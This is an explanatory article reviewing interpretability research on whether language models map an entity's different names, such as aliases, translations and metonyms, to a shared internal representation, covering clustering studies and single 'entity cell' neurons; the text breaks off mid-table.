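# How language models represent one entity under many names: aliases, metonyms and translations

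## What would it mean for a language model to treat several names as one entity?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large collections of text. In those collections, the same thing usually has several names. Journalists write "the United States", "America" and "the US" for the same country, often within a single article, and they write "Washington" when they mean its government. Chinese writers call the country "美国", and Russian writers call it "Соединённые Штаты". For a language model, these names begin as different strings of characters, and the training text doesn't label them as names for one country. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, ask whether training nevertheless produces one internal representation that all these names lead to, or a separate one for each name.

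An entity is a particular thing in the world, such as a person, a state or an organisation. A mention is a single use of a word or phrase in a text to refer to an entity, and its surface form is the string of characters used. If "America" appears five times in an article as a name for the country, those are five mentions with one surface form.

### Kinds of names

An entity's canonical name is the form that a reference work uses as standard, such as "United States", the title of English Wikipedia's article on the country. Any other surface form for the same entity, such as "America", "the US" or "USA", is an alias. Wikipedia has many aliases among its redirect pages, which forward a reader from "NYT", for example, to the article "The New York Times". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) grouped aliases from these redirects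 into alternative names and abbreviations ("Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder), spelling variants ("Nicolas Sarközy") and typical errors ("Christian Ronaldo"). They had to choose the categories by hand because some redirects are not aliases. For instance, a book's title may forward to the article on its author.

In "Washington rejected the offer", "Washington" is a metonym, a name used for something related to what it usually names. Here the city's name refers to the government based there. A government is not a country, so it is less clear how closely a model should link "Washington" to "the United States" than how closely it should link "America" to "the United States".

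Translations can belong to more than one of these types, since every language has its own canonical names and aliases. "Соединённые Штаты" translates "United States" word for word, but Russian Wikipedia titles its article with the longer "Соединённые Штаты Америки", which makes the shorter form an alias within Russian. The Chinese name "美国" shares neither letters nor literal meaning with "United States". It combines a character from a phonetic spelling of "America" with the character for "country".

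### Many names for one thing, many things under one name

Entity linking, the task of connecting a name in a text to the right entry in a database, faces two problems that are older than language models. *Machine Learning with World Knowledge* (2017), a survey, calls them variability, where one entity has many names, and ambiguity, where one name can refer to many entities. "Washington", for example, can mean a city, a state, a person or a government. *Pangloss* (2018), a paper on entity linking in noisy text, gives the example of "Tesla", which can mean a man or a machine. *OpenTapioca* (2019), a paper on linking names to the database Wikidata, points out that even "USA" can stand for the country (item Q30) or the United States Army (item Q9212).

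Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measure each problem in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. For ambiguity they use entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a name's mentions that refer to the i-th entity with that name. H is zero when only one entity has the name. If writers used "Washington" equally often for the city, the state, the president and the government, H would be log 4, or about 1.39. If nine in ten mentions referred to the city and the rest to the state, H would be about 0.33.

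To measure variability, they take every pair of an entity's names, count the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over the pairs. "US" and "USA" differ by one edit in three characters, which gives 0.33. Turning "America" into either of them takes seven edits in seven characters (counting capitals as distinct letters), so both of its pairs score 1, and the average for the three names is about 0.78. The measure considers only spelling, so "America" and "USA" get the maximum score even though nearly every reader of English knows both.

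A program that compared only the strings would get both problems wrong. It would separate "America" from "the US" and merge Washington the state with Washington the city. The first problem requires knowledge of the world, and the second requires attention to context. An entity linker returns an identifier, such as Q30, so anyone can check whether it treated two names as one entity. A language model returns only text, so researchers have to infer this from its inner workings or its answers.

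### From a name to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be one token, while a longer or rarer one may take several, as when "United States" becomes "United" and "States". *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how the model then looks up each token in a large table and retrieves a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. "America" and "美国" occupy different rows of that table. Training can make two rows similar, but a name that spans several tokens has no row of its own, so later stages of the model have to build a representation of it from its tokens.

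Those stages are the layers, often several dozen of them, stacked one on another. Each layer updates the vector at every token in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

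A token's hidden state is the vector that a model holds for it after a given layer. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with every item in the vocabulary and turns the comparisons into probabilities for the next token. Given "The capital of the United States is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Washington". The model then appends a token and repeats the process.

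In models of this kind, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at "United" is the same whether the next word is "States" or "Kingdom". The model has the whole name available only at the name's last token, and Sakata and colleagues, like many others, take their measurements there.

### Neurons, features and probes

A hidden state is too large to read directly, so researchers break it down in several ways. The smallest unit they commonly examine is the neuron, which is part of a feed-forward block. Each neuron has two vectors. The first acts as a detector, and the neuron activates more strongly the better the incoming hidden state matches it. The neuron multiplies the second vector by this activation and adds the result to the hidden state. Many current models also multiply by a gating factor, but the two vectors play the same roles. One can imagine a neuron whose detector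 matches every name of the United States and whose output makes facts about the country available to later layers.

Most neurons are less selective than that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of things. A common explanation is that models represent more things than they have neurons, and do so by giving each thing its own direction in the space of activity rather than its own neuron. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable thing.

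Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network trained on the language model's hidden states. It converts each hidden state x into a list of feature activations a, typically 16 to 128 times as long as x, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero, so each hidden state uses only a few features. Zhang and colleagues warn that broad, frequent features can crowd out narrow, rare ones during training, which suggests that a prominent country is more likely to get its own feature than an obscure firm.

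Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features without a researcher specifying what to look for. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a chosen property from hidden states, such as which entity a mention refers to. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows a correlation, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds in the hidden state. A probe trained on both "the US" and "America" may also have learned two separate patterns with the same label, so a stronger test is to train it on some of an entity's names and evaluate it on others.

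Researchers have to interfere with a model's internal activity to find out what the model uses. In ablation, they suppress or reverse part of that activity and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy activity from one run of the model into another to see what information it carries. For example, copying activity from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" can change the answer from Paris to Rome.

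### Three tests of sameness

With these tools, "the model treats the names as one entity" can mean at least three things, and each has its own test.

One test is whether the hidden states for the different names lie close together. Closeness alone would be weak evidence, because names of similar things also lie near each other. A model could place "America" close to "the US" only because it places all countries in one region. Sakata and colleagues therefore require that the region around an entity's mentions contain most of those mentions and few mentions of anything else.

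A causal test involves changing one internal part of a model and checking whether this affects the entity under every name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) reversed the activation of a single neuron in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model lost most of its recall about Barack Obama, while its recall about Donald Trump stayed nearly intact. To test whether a model treats two names as one entity, a researcher would find the neuron using one name and ask questions using the other. If suppressing a part found using "the United States" also stops the model from answering questions about "America", the two names depend on the same part of the model.

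The behavioural test checks whether the model correctly answers the same questions about an entity under every name, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Nishida and colleagues keep the question and the correct answer fixed and change only the name, for example from "Pelé" to "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". A pair of answers counts as evidence that the model treats the names as one entity only if both are right. Two wrong answers are also consistent, but the model may simply never have learned the fact.

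Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, sentences with a blank to fill. The model gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America", a clear failure of behaviour. It gave Beijing for "China" but Bangkok for "Cathay", an old name for China. When Cao and colleagues tried up to five names for each entity on four models of that period, on average fewer than 40% of predictions stayed the same. These models are older and smaller than current ones, so the figure can't be used to estimate how current models would perform.

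Cao and colleagues looked only at answers, which don't establish how close the hidden states for "the U.S." and "America" were. If the two states were close, a probe could label both mentions correctly while later layers responded to a small remaining difference and produced two different capitals.

A model can also pass the test of behaviour but fail the test of cause. If its training data contained "the capital of the United States is Washington" and "America's capital, Washington" thousands of times each, the model could store a separate association for each name and answer correctly under both. An ablation that removed the answer for "the United States" could then leave the answer for "America" intact.

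A model's behaviour can also mislead because some names contain clues. Someone who has never heard of *The New York Times* can guess its home city from the full name, but much less easily from "NYT". If a model answers correctly for the full name and wrongly for the abbreviation, the reason may be the missing clue rather than a missing link between the two names. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such shortcuts inflated language models' scores on factual questions.

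### Why it matters to someone inspecting a model

The difference between these tests matters in practice to anyone examining how a model treats a particular state, firm or person. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the features of models from different developers. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they strengthened the American exceptionalism feature, the model began to assert American superiority.

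Their search had no particular target. An inspector with a specific target, such as a company that a model may have learned to favour, must start from a name, usually the canonical one. If the model uses one representation of the company for all its names, a search with the canonical name will also cover the abbreviation, the former name and the Chinese name. If it has several representations, the inspector must search for each separately, because finding nothing in one doesn't rule out a problem in the others. Ambiguous names can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. For example, a monitor for the US government that responds to every "Washington" will also flag a guide to hiking in the Cascades.

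## Do different names for one entity end up in the same place inside a model?

Before different names can lead to the same representation, the model has to combine the tokens of each name into a representation of the entity, a step researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though their model received the word as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian".

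### Assembling a name from its tokens

Adding the tokens together would not be enough. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a team at Google DeepMind studied how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport. In the first two layers, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) bring the first name to the surname's position. The hidden state there is then roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". Any linear function f of such a sum obeys

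f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear function that gave Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan high scores for basketball would also have to give a high score to at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The model therefore needs a non-linear step, which the team located in the next five feed-forward blocks. Those blocks alone recovered the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set, though the team could not explain how. When the team suppressed neurons one at a time and checked nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for the others. This is evidence against the simple idea that certain entity neurons detect the pair "Michael" and "Jordan" and then supply every fact about him.

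Feed-forward blocks also add information about the entity a name refers to. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* using the logit lens, which reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one, to see which words the model would predict from it. In a late layer of GPT-2, the top-ranked words at the end of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the fifty top-ranked tokens at each layer that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. At the name's last token, this share approached 50% in the later layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks early in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks cut it by less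 than 30%.

This pattern does not hold for every family of models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward blocks matter most for factual recall in GPT-style models, whereas models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

While facts about an entity accumulate at the last token of its name, traces of the name's wording fade. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers at the last token of a name, but not at other tokens. For "Star Wars", this would mean that a probe at "Wars" soon fails to recover "Star", and even "Wars" itself. If the wording really disappeared, aliases could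 more easily reach a shared representation, because less would distinguish them. But a linear probe can also fail because the information has changed form.

### Different tokens, one destination

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) effectively ran a small-scale test of convergence in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and split them, for example into "ca" and "ts". They checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the whole word's vector than to any other in the model's input vocabulary. At layer 15, this was true for more than 80% of the words. When they introduced typing errors instead, the figure was about 40%. Misspellings are among the aliases that Wikipedia's redirects cover, so this is some evidence that two written forms can lead to the same place, though much less reliably than two splits of the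 same form.

Words that are always split into several tokens have no vector of their own to compare with. To test these words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state into a new prompt in which the model had to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the word.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the process. It uses pairs of split words that share one token, such as "poor" and "error", which can both end in the token "or". After the split, Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well and "error" badly, judging by how closely the final piece's late hidden state matches that of the unsplit word. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved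 the result 53% of the way towards the model's representation of "poor".

For pairs that share their first token instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output again closed 53%. Attention thus carries a signal about the earlier token to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Words with more tokens take a few more layers, but even for six-token words, Llama-2-7B did most of this combining within its first seven layers.

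The process can go wrong even when the spelling is identical. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts much the same next words as it does after the unsplit word, including "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model favours "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Similar problems can occur with names, because small changes in form change the tokens. Feucht and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. However, Busigin and Pinter could not test names that the tokenizer always splits, because their method needs a single-token version for comparison.

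### Is the whole name in its last token?

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took names from a standard labelled news dataset. They inserted the hidden state at a name's last token into the model as if it were an input token, and added a trained vector that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With Phi-2, the same procedure recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the model does not simply store whatever tokens came before. Success depended more on how often a name appears in a large training corpus than on how many tokens it has.

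When Morand and colleagues also let Phi-2 see the original sentence, its success rate rose to 93%, because the model could use the hidden state to find the name in the sentence and copy it. They concluded that the last token's hidden state generally does not contain the entire name. Compared with using the last token alone, averaging the hidden states of all the name's tokens made the name easier to reproduce but made related facts, such as a landmark's country, harder to derive.

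These results set a limit on how far aliases can merge. If a model can write out "NYC" from one hidden state and "New York City" from another, the two states must differ at least in what they encode about the name. Morand and colleagues scored "New York City" as a failure when the original was "NYC", so in some of their failures the state may have identified the city but not the wording. In one example, their method produced "Paris" from Phi-2's hidden state for "City of Lights". This illustrates that a state can lead to the entity under a name that the text never used, though one example cannot show how common this is.

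### Measuring whether aliases share a region

Sakata and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states for mentions of the same entity, even when they differ, lie close together compared with its states for other entities. They took labelled mentions from ZELDA, a dataset for training systems to decide which entity a name refers to, and kept entities with at least five mentions. This left 7,877 entities with about 24,300 names in total, in roughly 164,500 sentences. They ran the sentences through GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and recorded the hidden state at each name's last token.

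Their measure starts with the centroid of each entity, which is the average of the hidden states for all its mentions:

bₑ = (1/|Xₑ|) Σ x, summed over the mentions x in Xₑ

They then assign every mention in the dataset to its nearest centroid. Class(e) is the set of mentions that truly refer to entity e, and Cluster(e) is the set of mentions that lie nearest to e's centroid. Two ratios compare them:

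purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(ê)| / |Cluster(e)|

inverse purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(e)| / |Class(e)|

Here ê is the entity with the most mentions in the cluster, normally e itself. Purity falls when the cluster contains mentions of other entities, and inverse purity falls when some of the entity's own mentions are outside it. Sakata and colleagues average each ratio over all entities, weighted by size, and combine the averages P and I into F1 = 2PI/(P + I).

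Suppose a dataset has ten mentions of the United States. Eight of them lie nearest to the country's centroid, and so do four mentions of the US government. Purity is 8/12, or 0.67, inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 for this cluster is about 0.73.

To see whether the score depends on how different an entity's names look, they sort entities by surface dissimilarity, the measure of variability from the previous section. For n names m₁ to mₙ, with L the number of single-character edits between two names, the formula is

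D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ L(mᵢ, mⱼ) / max(|mᵢ|, |mⱼ|), summed over all pairs i < j

For "US", "USA" and "Washington", the pair scores are 0.33, 1.0 and 1.0, so D is 0.78. D is also 0.78 for "US", "USA" and "America", even though "Washington" is a metonym and "America" is an alias.

### What Sakata and colleagues found

They plotted F1 against difficulty and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is close to the average F1 over all levels of difficulty. For names that several entities share, the five models scored 0.80 to 0.89 at their best layers. For entities with several names, they scored 0.66 to 0.84. GPT-2 scored lowest on these, and the four larger models were within 0.02 of one another. They caution against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because one groups the data by name and the other by entity. The change in each score from layer to layer is more informative,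 as these values for Llama-2 7B show.

| Layer | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any layer) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

"Georgia" illustrates the column for shared names. At layer 0, every "Georgia" has the same vector, whether the sentence is about the country or the US state. By layer 8, the mentions form two groups. Across all ambiguous names, the score stays high to the final layer.

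For entities with several names, the score climbs more gradually. The largest increase comes in the second layer, where Busigin and Pinter found that the same model assembles split words. After layer 8 the score declines steadily to 0.64 in the final layer, below the 0.70 it reached after layer 2. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing the next word interferes with the grouping. Someone who examined only the last layer would therefore underestimate how closely the model associates an entity's names.

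Very different names remain a problem at every layer. In all five models, F1 dropped noticeably for entities with D above 0.8. One is the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", for which Llama-2 7B scored about 0.5. A shared representation would be most useful for these entities, because simply comparing spellings can't connect their names.

### What counts as the same place

A score can be high even if an entity's names are in different places. If a model put all mentions of "the US" in one spot and all mentions of "America" in another, the centroid would lie between the two spots, and every mention would still count as correctly placed as long as no other entity's centroid was nearer. Purity and inverse purity therefore don't measure whether the names merge. That would require comparing the distance between a "US" mention and an "America" mention with the distance between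 two "US" mentions.

The score also depends on the number of dimensions. Sakata and colleagues found that random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-2 7B's hidden states, score 0.99. This happens because each vector is included in the average that defines its own centroid. With n random mentions per entity in d dimensions, the expected squared distance from a mention to its own centroid is proportional to d(1 − 1/n), and to another entity's centroid, d(1 + 1/n). With enough dimensions, this small difference outweighs chance variation, so nearly every mention counts as correct even though the vectors contain no information about the entities.

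They therefore reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions, where random vectors score 0.01 and Llama-2 7B still scores 0.91 on the full dataset. But they used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct entity labels to choose directions along which different entities lie far apart and mentions of the same entity lie close together, so the method selects for the same pattern that the score measures. The result shows that a model's hidden states contain directions along which an entity's mentions group together, but not that those directions are prominent in the full hidden state or that later layers use them.

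FastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, is a useful baseline because its vectors went through the same reduction. On the full dataset it scored 0.85, the same as GPT-2 and 0.06 below Llama-2 7B, so most of the headline score can be reached without a language model that reads the sentence. On entities with several names, FastText's AUC was 0.61, against 0.66 for GPT-2 and 0.82 to 0.84 for the larger models. Even a baseline that gave each distinct name its own random vector reached 0.41, presumably because a single name often accounts for many of an entity's mentions. The larger models can therefore be credited with a gain of about 0.2 over FastText, not with their full scores.

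### The name or the sentence around it?

That gain could have two sources. The model may have learned during training that "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" are the same team, and retrieve that fact from the name. Or it may place the two names together because both appear in sentences about the same league, players and city. Only the first would help the model recognise the team in a sentence that gives few clues.

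Sakata and colleagues designed the experiment so that the model could use the whole sentence to represent each name. They fed in each sentence twice ("Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris.") and recorded the model's representation of the name in the second copy, after it had processed everything that followed the name in the first. A monitor that reads an ordinary document once would have less context for each name, especially one near the beginning.

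It might be possible to isolate the name's contribution in the early layers, before the model has mixed in much of the context. Busigin and Pinter found some support for this. They trained a probe on isolated words to predict whether the model would successfully reconstruct a split word, and in an early layer of Llama-2-7B the probe worked almost as well on words in full sentences. The score for several names is already 0.70 at layer 2, which might suggest that much of the grouping comes from the names themselves.

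The scores for "Georgia" and other shared names complicate this reading. Their rise from 0.38 to 0.81 in the first layer can only come from the surrounding text, because the names are identical. A neighbouring word may be enough, as in "Atlanta, Georgia". Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because random vectors score 0.67 on ambiguous names. Each name has only a few candidate entities, and every mention pulls its own entity's centroid towards itself. This effect can't occur at layer 0, where the vectors are identical. Once the sentence makes them differ at all, the score could rise substantially even if the differences had nothing to do with which Georgia the writer meant. The best scores, 0.80 to 0.89, still exceed 0.67, so the models do separate the entities, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with layer 0 suggests.

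Two changes to the experiment would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the context. One is to put each alias into the same uninformative sentence, such as "They talked about X", and measure whether the aliases still group together. The other is to choose the 20 dimensions using some of an entity's names and score the grouping on the rest. Sakata and colleagues trained a linear probe that reached an F1 of about 0.9 on held-out mentions, but they split the data by mention rather than by name, so the same names could have appeared in the training data.

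### Does the model use the shared region?

Sakata and colleagues also copied hidden states for names into a prompt that asked Llama-2 13B to choose between two entities. The wrong option was always the entity with the most similar representation, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the hidden state carries information about identity that the model can use. But entities with better-separated clusters were only slightly easier to identify (the correlation was 0.18), so the F1 score is a poor predictor of how well the model will recognise a particular entity.

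In a smaller test, Llama-2 7B completed statements about when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters. On average, 71% of its answers agreed across names for 20 organisations that each had similar-looking names, compared with 39% for 20 organisations that each had very different names. This fits the idea that scattered representations lead to inconsistent factual answers, but it doesn't establish the cause, because a model may know less about organisations with unusual aliases.

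### How far the results extend to newer models

The five models date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Almost all the improvement came between GPT-2 and Llama 2, with little difference between Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, so there is no clear trend to extend to current models. In later experiments, Morand and colleagues and Busigin and Pinter studied how models assemble a name, but neither group measured whether aliases converge.

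If a larger model is also trained on more text, that text probably includes more sentences that connect "Taugrés" with "Saski Baskonia", which could reduce the drop for entities with very different names. Morand and colleagues' finding about frequency suggests that the benefit would be uneven. A country's common aliases appear very often in training data, while a small company's former name may appear in only a few documents, even in the training data of a large model.

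## Is there a single neuron for an entity, whatever it is called?

Sakata and colleagues looked for entities in the whole hidden state. A single neuron that activated for every name of an entity would be much easier to find and switch off. Yona and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that come close to this for some well-known people and places. They call these neurons entity cells, by analogy with the "grandmother cells" of neuroscience.

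### Concept cells in the brain and in CLIP

A review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, traces the idea of such a neuron in the brain to the 1960s, when the neuroscientist Lettvin proposed cells that respond to a picture of one familiar person, such as one's grandmother. Experimental support came in 2005, when Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*). One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Of the 132 cells or small groups of cells that responded to any picture, only eight responded to both an individual and the matching name.

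Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person, because some of the cells they recorded responded to two people. They could also show each patient only about ninety pictures, so they could easily have missed other people or things that a cell responded to. Their best-known cell, which responded to Jennifer Aniston, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a concept as the activity of a whole group of cells. A person's picture and name each activate a different part of the group, and that part then activates the rest. If language models worked this way, two aliases could lead to the same representation even if they first activated different neurons.

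Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI system that connects images with text. One of its neurons responds to the comic-book character Spider-Man, a photograph of a spider and an image of the word "spider". An accompanying article, OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. A model can therefore recognise an entity without an obvious neuron for it.

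### How to search for an entity's neuron

Yona and colleagues took 200 entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most consistently to each one. They first ran the model on 399 general statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every neuron's activation. They then gave the model two prompts per entity of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", with attributes such as "founder", "budget" and "main criticism". At the name's last token, they converted each neuron's activation a into a normalised score:

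z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A z of 10 means that the neuron's activation is ten standard deviations above its usual level. The stability score combines the values of z from an entity's prompts:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

A neuron has a high S if it responds strongly to the entity's name and about equally whichever attribute comes before it. The neuron with the highest S in the model becomes the candidate for that entity.

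With only two prompts, a neuron that responds weakly can outscore one that responds strongly if its two values happen to be almost equal, because the denominator of S is then very small. A neuron with z values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so its S is 121. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 has a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its S is about 906. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

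For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, the model's first six. The only exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27. The score S may favour early layers, because attention has had less opportunity there to mix the attribute into the hidden state at the name. A neuron's response to "Paris" would then vary less between "The founder of Paris" and "The budget of Paris", which raises S. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the top neurons by the same score were deeper and more widely spread in four other model families.

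A high S also doesn't show how a neuron responds to other entities. The formula compares an entity only with general statements, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president could rank first for all of them. Only an intervention can show whether a candidate neuron matters for one entity in particular.

### Suppressing the neuron

To test this, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in twenty steps from 1 to −3. At 1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it contributes nothing, and at −3 it contributes three times its normal amount with the opposite sign. The comparison of Obama and Trump in the first section came from this procedure. Reversing the neuron's contribution does more than remove information, because it also pushes the hidden state away from the entity. Reversal can therefore show that the neuron influences the model's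 recall of facts about the entity, but not that the model would fail without the neuron.

An automated check then marked each of the 200 neurons as trustworthy or not, based on whether suppressing it affected recall of the entity, whether it was in an early layer and whether the model still functioned. Of the 200, 131 passed. The pass rate was higher for locations (56 of 82) than for people (26 of 48). The set contained only six organisations, four of which passed, so it offers little evidence about companies or government agencies.

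### Switching the neuron on without the name

The second intervention tests whether the neuron can stand in for the name. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with the placeholder "X", so that the model could no longer tell whom or what the question was about. At the position of "X", they set the neurons in the relevant layer to their average activations across entities. They then changed only the entity's own neuron:

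new activation = m + α(v − m)

In this formula, m is the neuron's average activation across entities, v is its activation for the entity in question, and α controls the strength. Setting α = 1 gives the neuron the value it would have had for the real name, while α = 200 moves it 200 times as far from the average.

Among 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, switching on the right neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% in the control conditions. Since the rest of the layer was set to values for the average entity, the neuron must have supplied most of the information about which entity the question was about.

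They also applied a stricter criterion to each entity. The correct answer had to reach at least 30% of the probability it had with the name present, and its relative probability had to exceed both the result without the intervention and the result with another entity's neuron by at least 0.05. Of the 131 trustworthy neurons, 74 met this criterion on their own. Switching on the top five neurons together raised the total only to 75.

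Both results may be somewhat optimistic. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 and used the best one for each entity, which gave every neuron nine chances to succeed. Strongly amplifying a neuron may also produce an answer that its normal activation would not. They also mostly scored only the first token of an answer, so a model about to write "New York" could be marked correct when the right answer was "New Jersey".

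Most entities kept the same top neuron after further training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, the top neuron was unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the trust check. A researcher could therefore find most of these neurons in the original model and look for them in the same place in the version that people use.

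### Does the same neuron respond to every name?

For names, the main evidence is three examples from Yona and colleagues, who repeated the search with different forms of each name. In Qwen2.5-7B, variants of "Barack Obama", even misspelled ones, led to neuron 10,941 in layer 2. The acronym "FBI" and the full name both led to neuron 11,955 in the same layer. Forms of "Paris" in several languages and scripts led to neuron 231 in layer 1.

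Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Any variant that still ends in "Obama" could activate a neuron that responds to the surname and not to Barack Obama in particular. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" share no words, so a neuron that activates on both must respond to something beyond spelling. The same applies to "Paris" in Latin and Chinese characters, though translations raise other questions.

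These results show only which neuron ranks first under each name, not whether suppressing the neuron found with "FBI" would also remove the facts the model gives under the full name.

Results from other models are weaker. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, only 42 of the 200 entities passed both the trust check and the test that switched neurons on. Variants of "Barack Obama" mostly led to related early neurons, but the match was less clean. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues added one between London and Paris, which separated the two entities better. For models from other developers, they counted how often the same neuron ranked first when they varied the name.

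| Model | Trustworthy neurons, of 200 | Of these, also pass when switched on | Same top neuron under other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Three worked examples |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

Outside the Qwen family, changing the form of the name changed the top neuron in at least half of the attempts. Each percentage comes from only ten attempts per kind of variation, so the differences between these four models may not mean much. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest agreement across names, but only five of its 40 trustworthy neurons could supply an entity's facts when switched on. A neuron can apparently respond to several names of an entity without giving the model much access to facts about that entity.

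### The entity or the last word of its name?

Yona and colleagues also published the full map of 200 entities and their neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The map contains some evidence that not every such neuron represents an entity. In three pairs, the two entities share a top neuron and their names end in the same word. This table compares them with three similar pairs that don't share a top neuron.

| Names | Same last word? | Top neuron | Trustworthy? |
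|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Yes | Same, layer 1 | Both |
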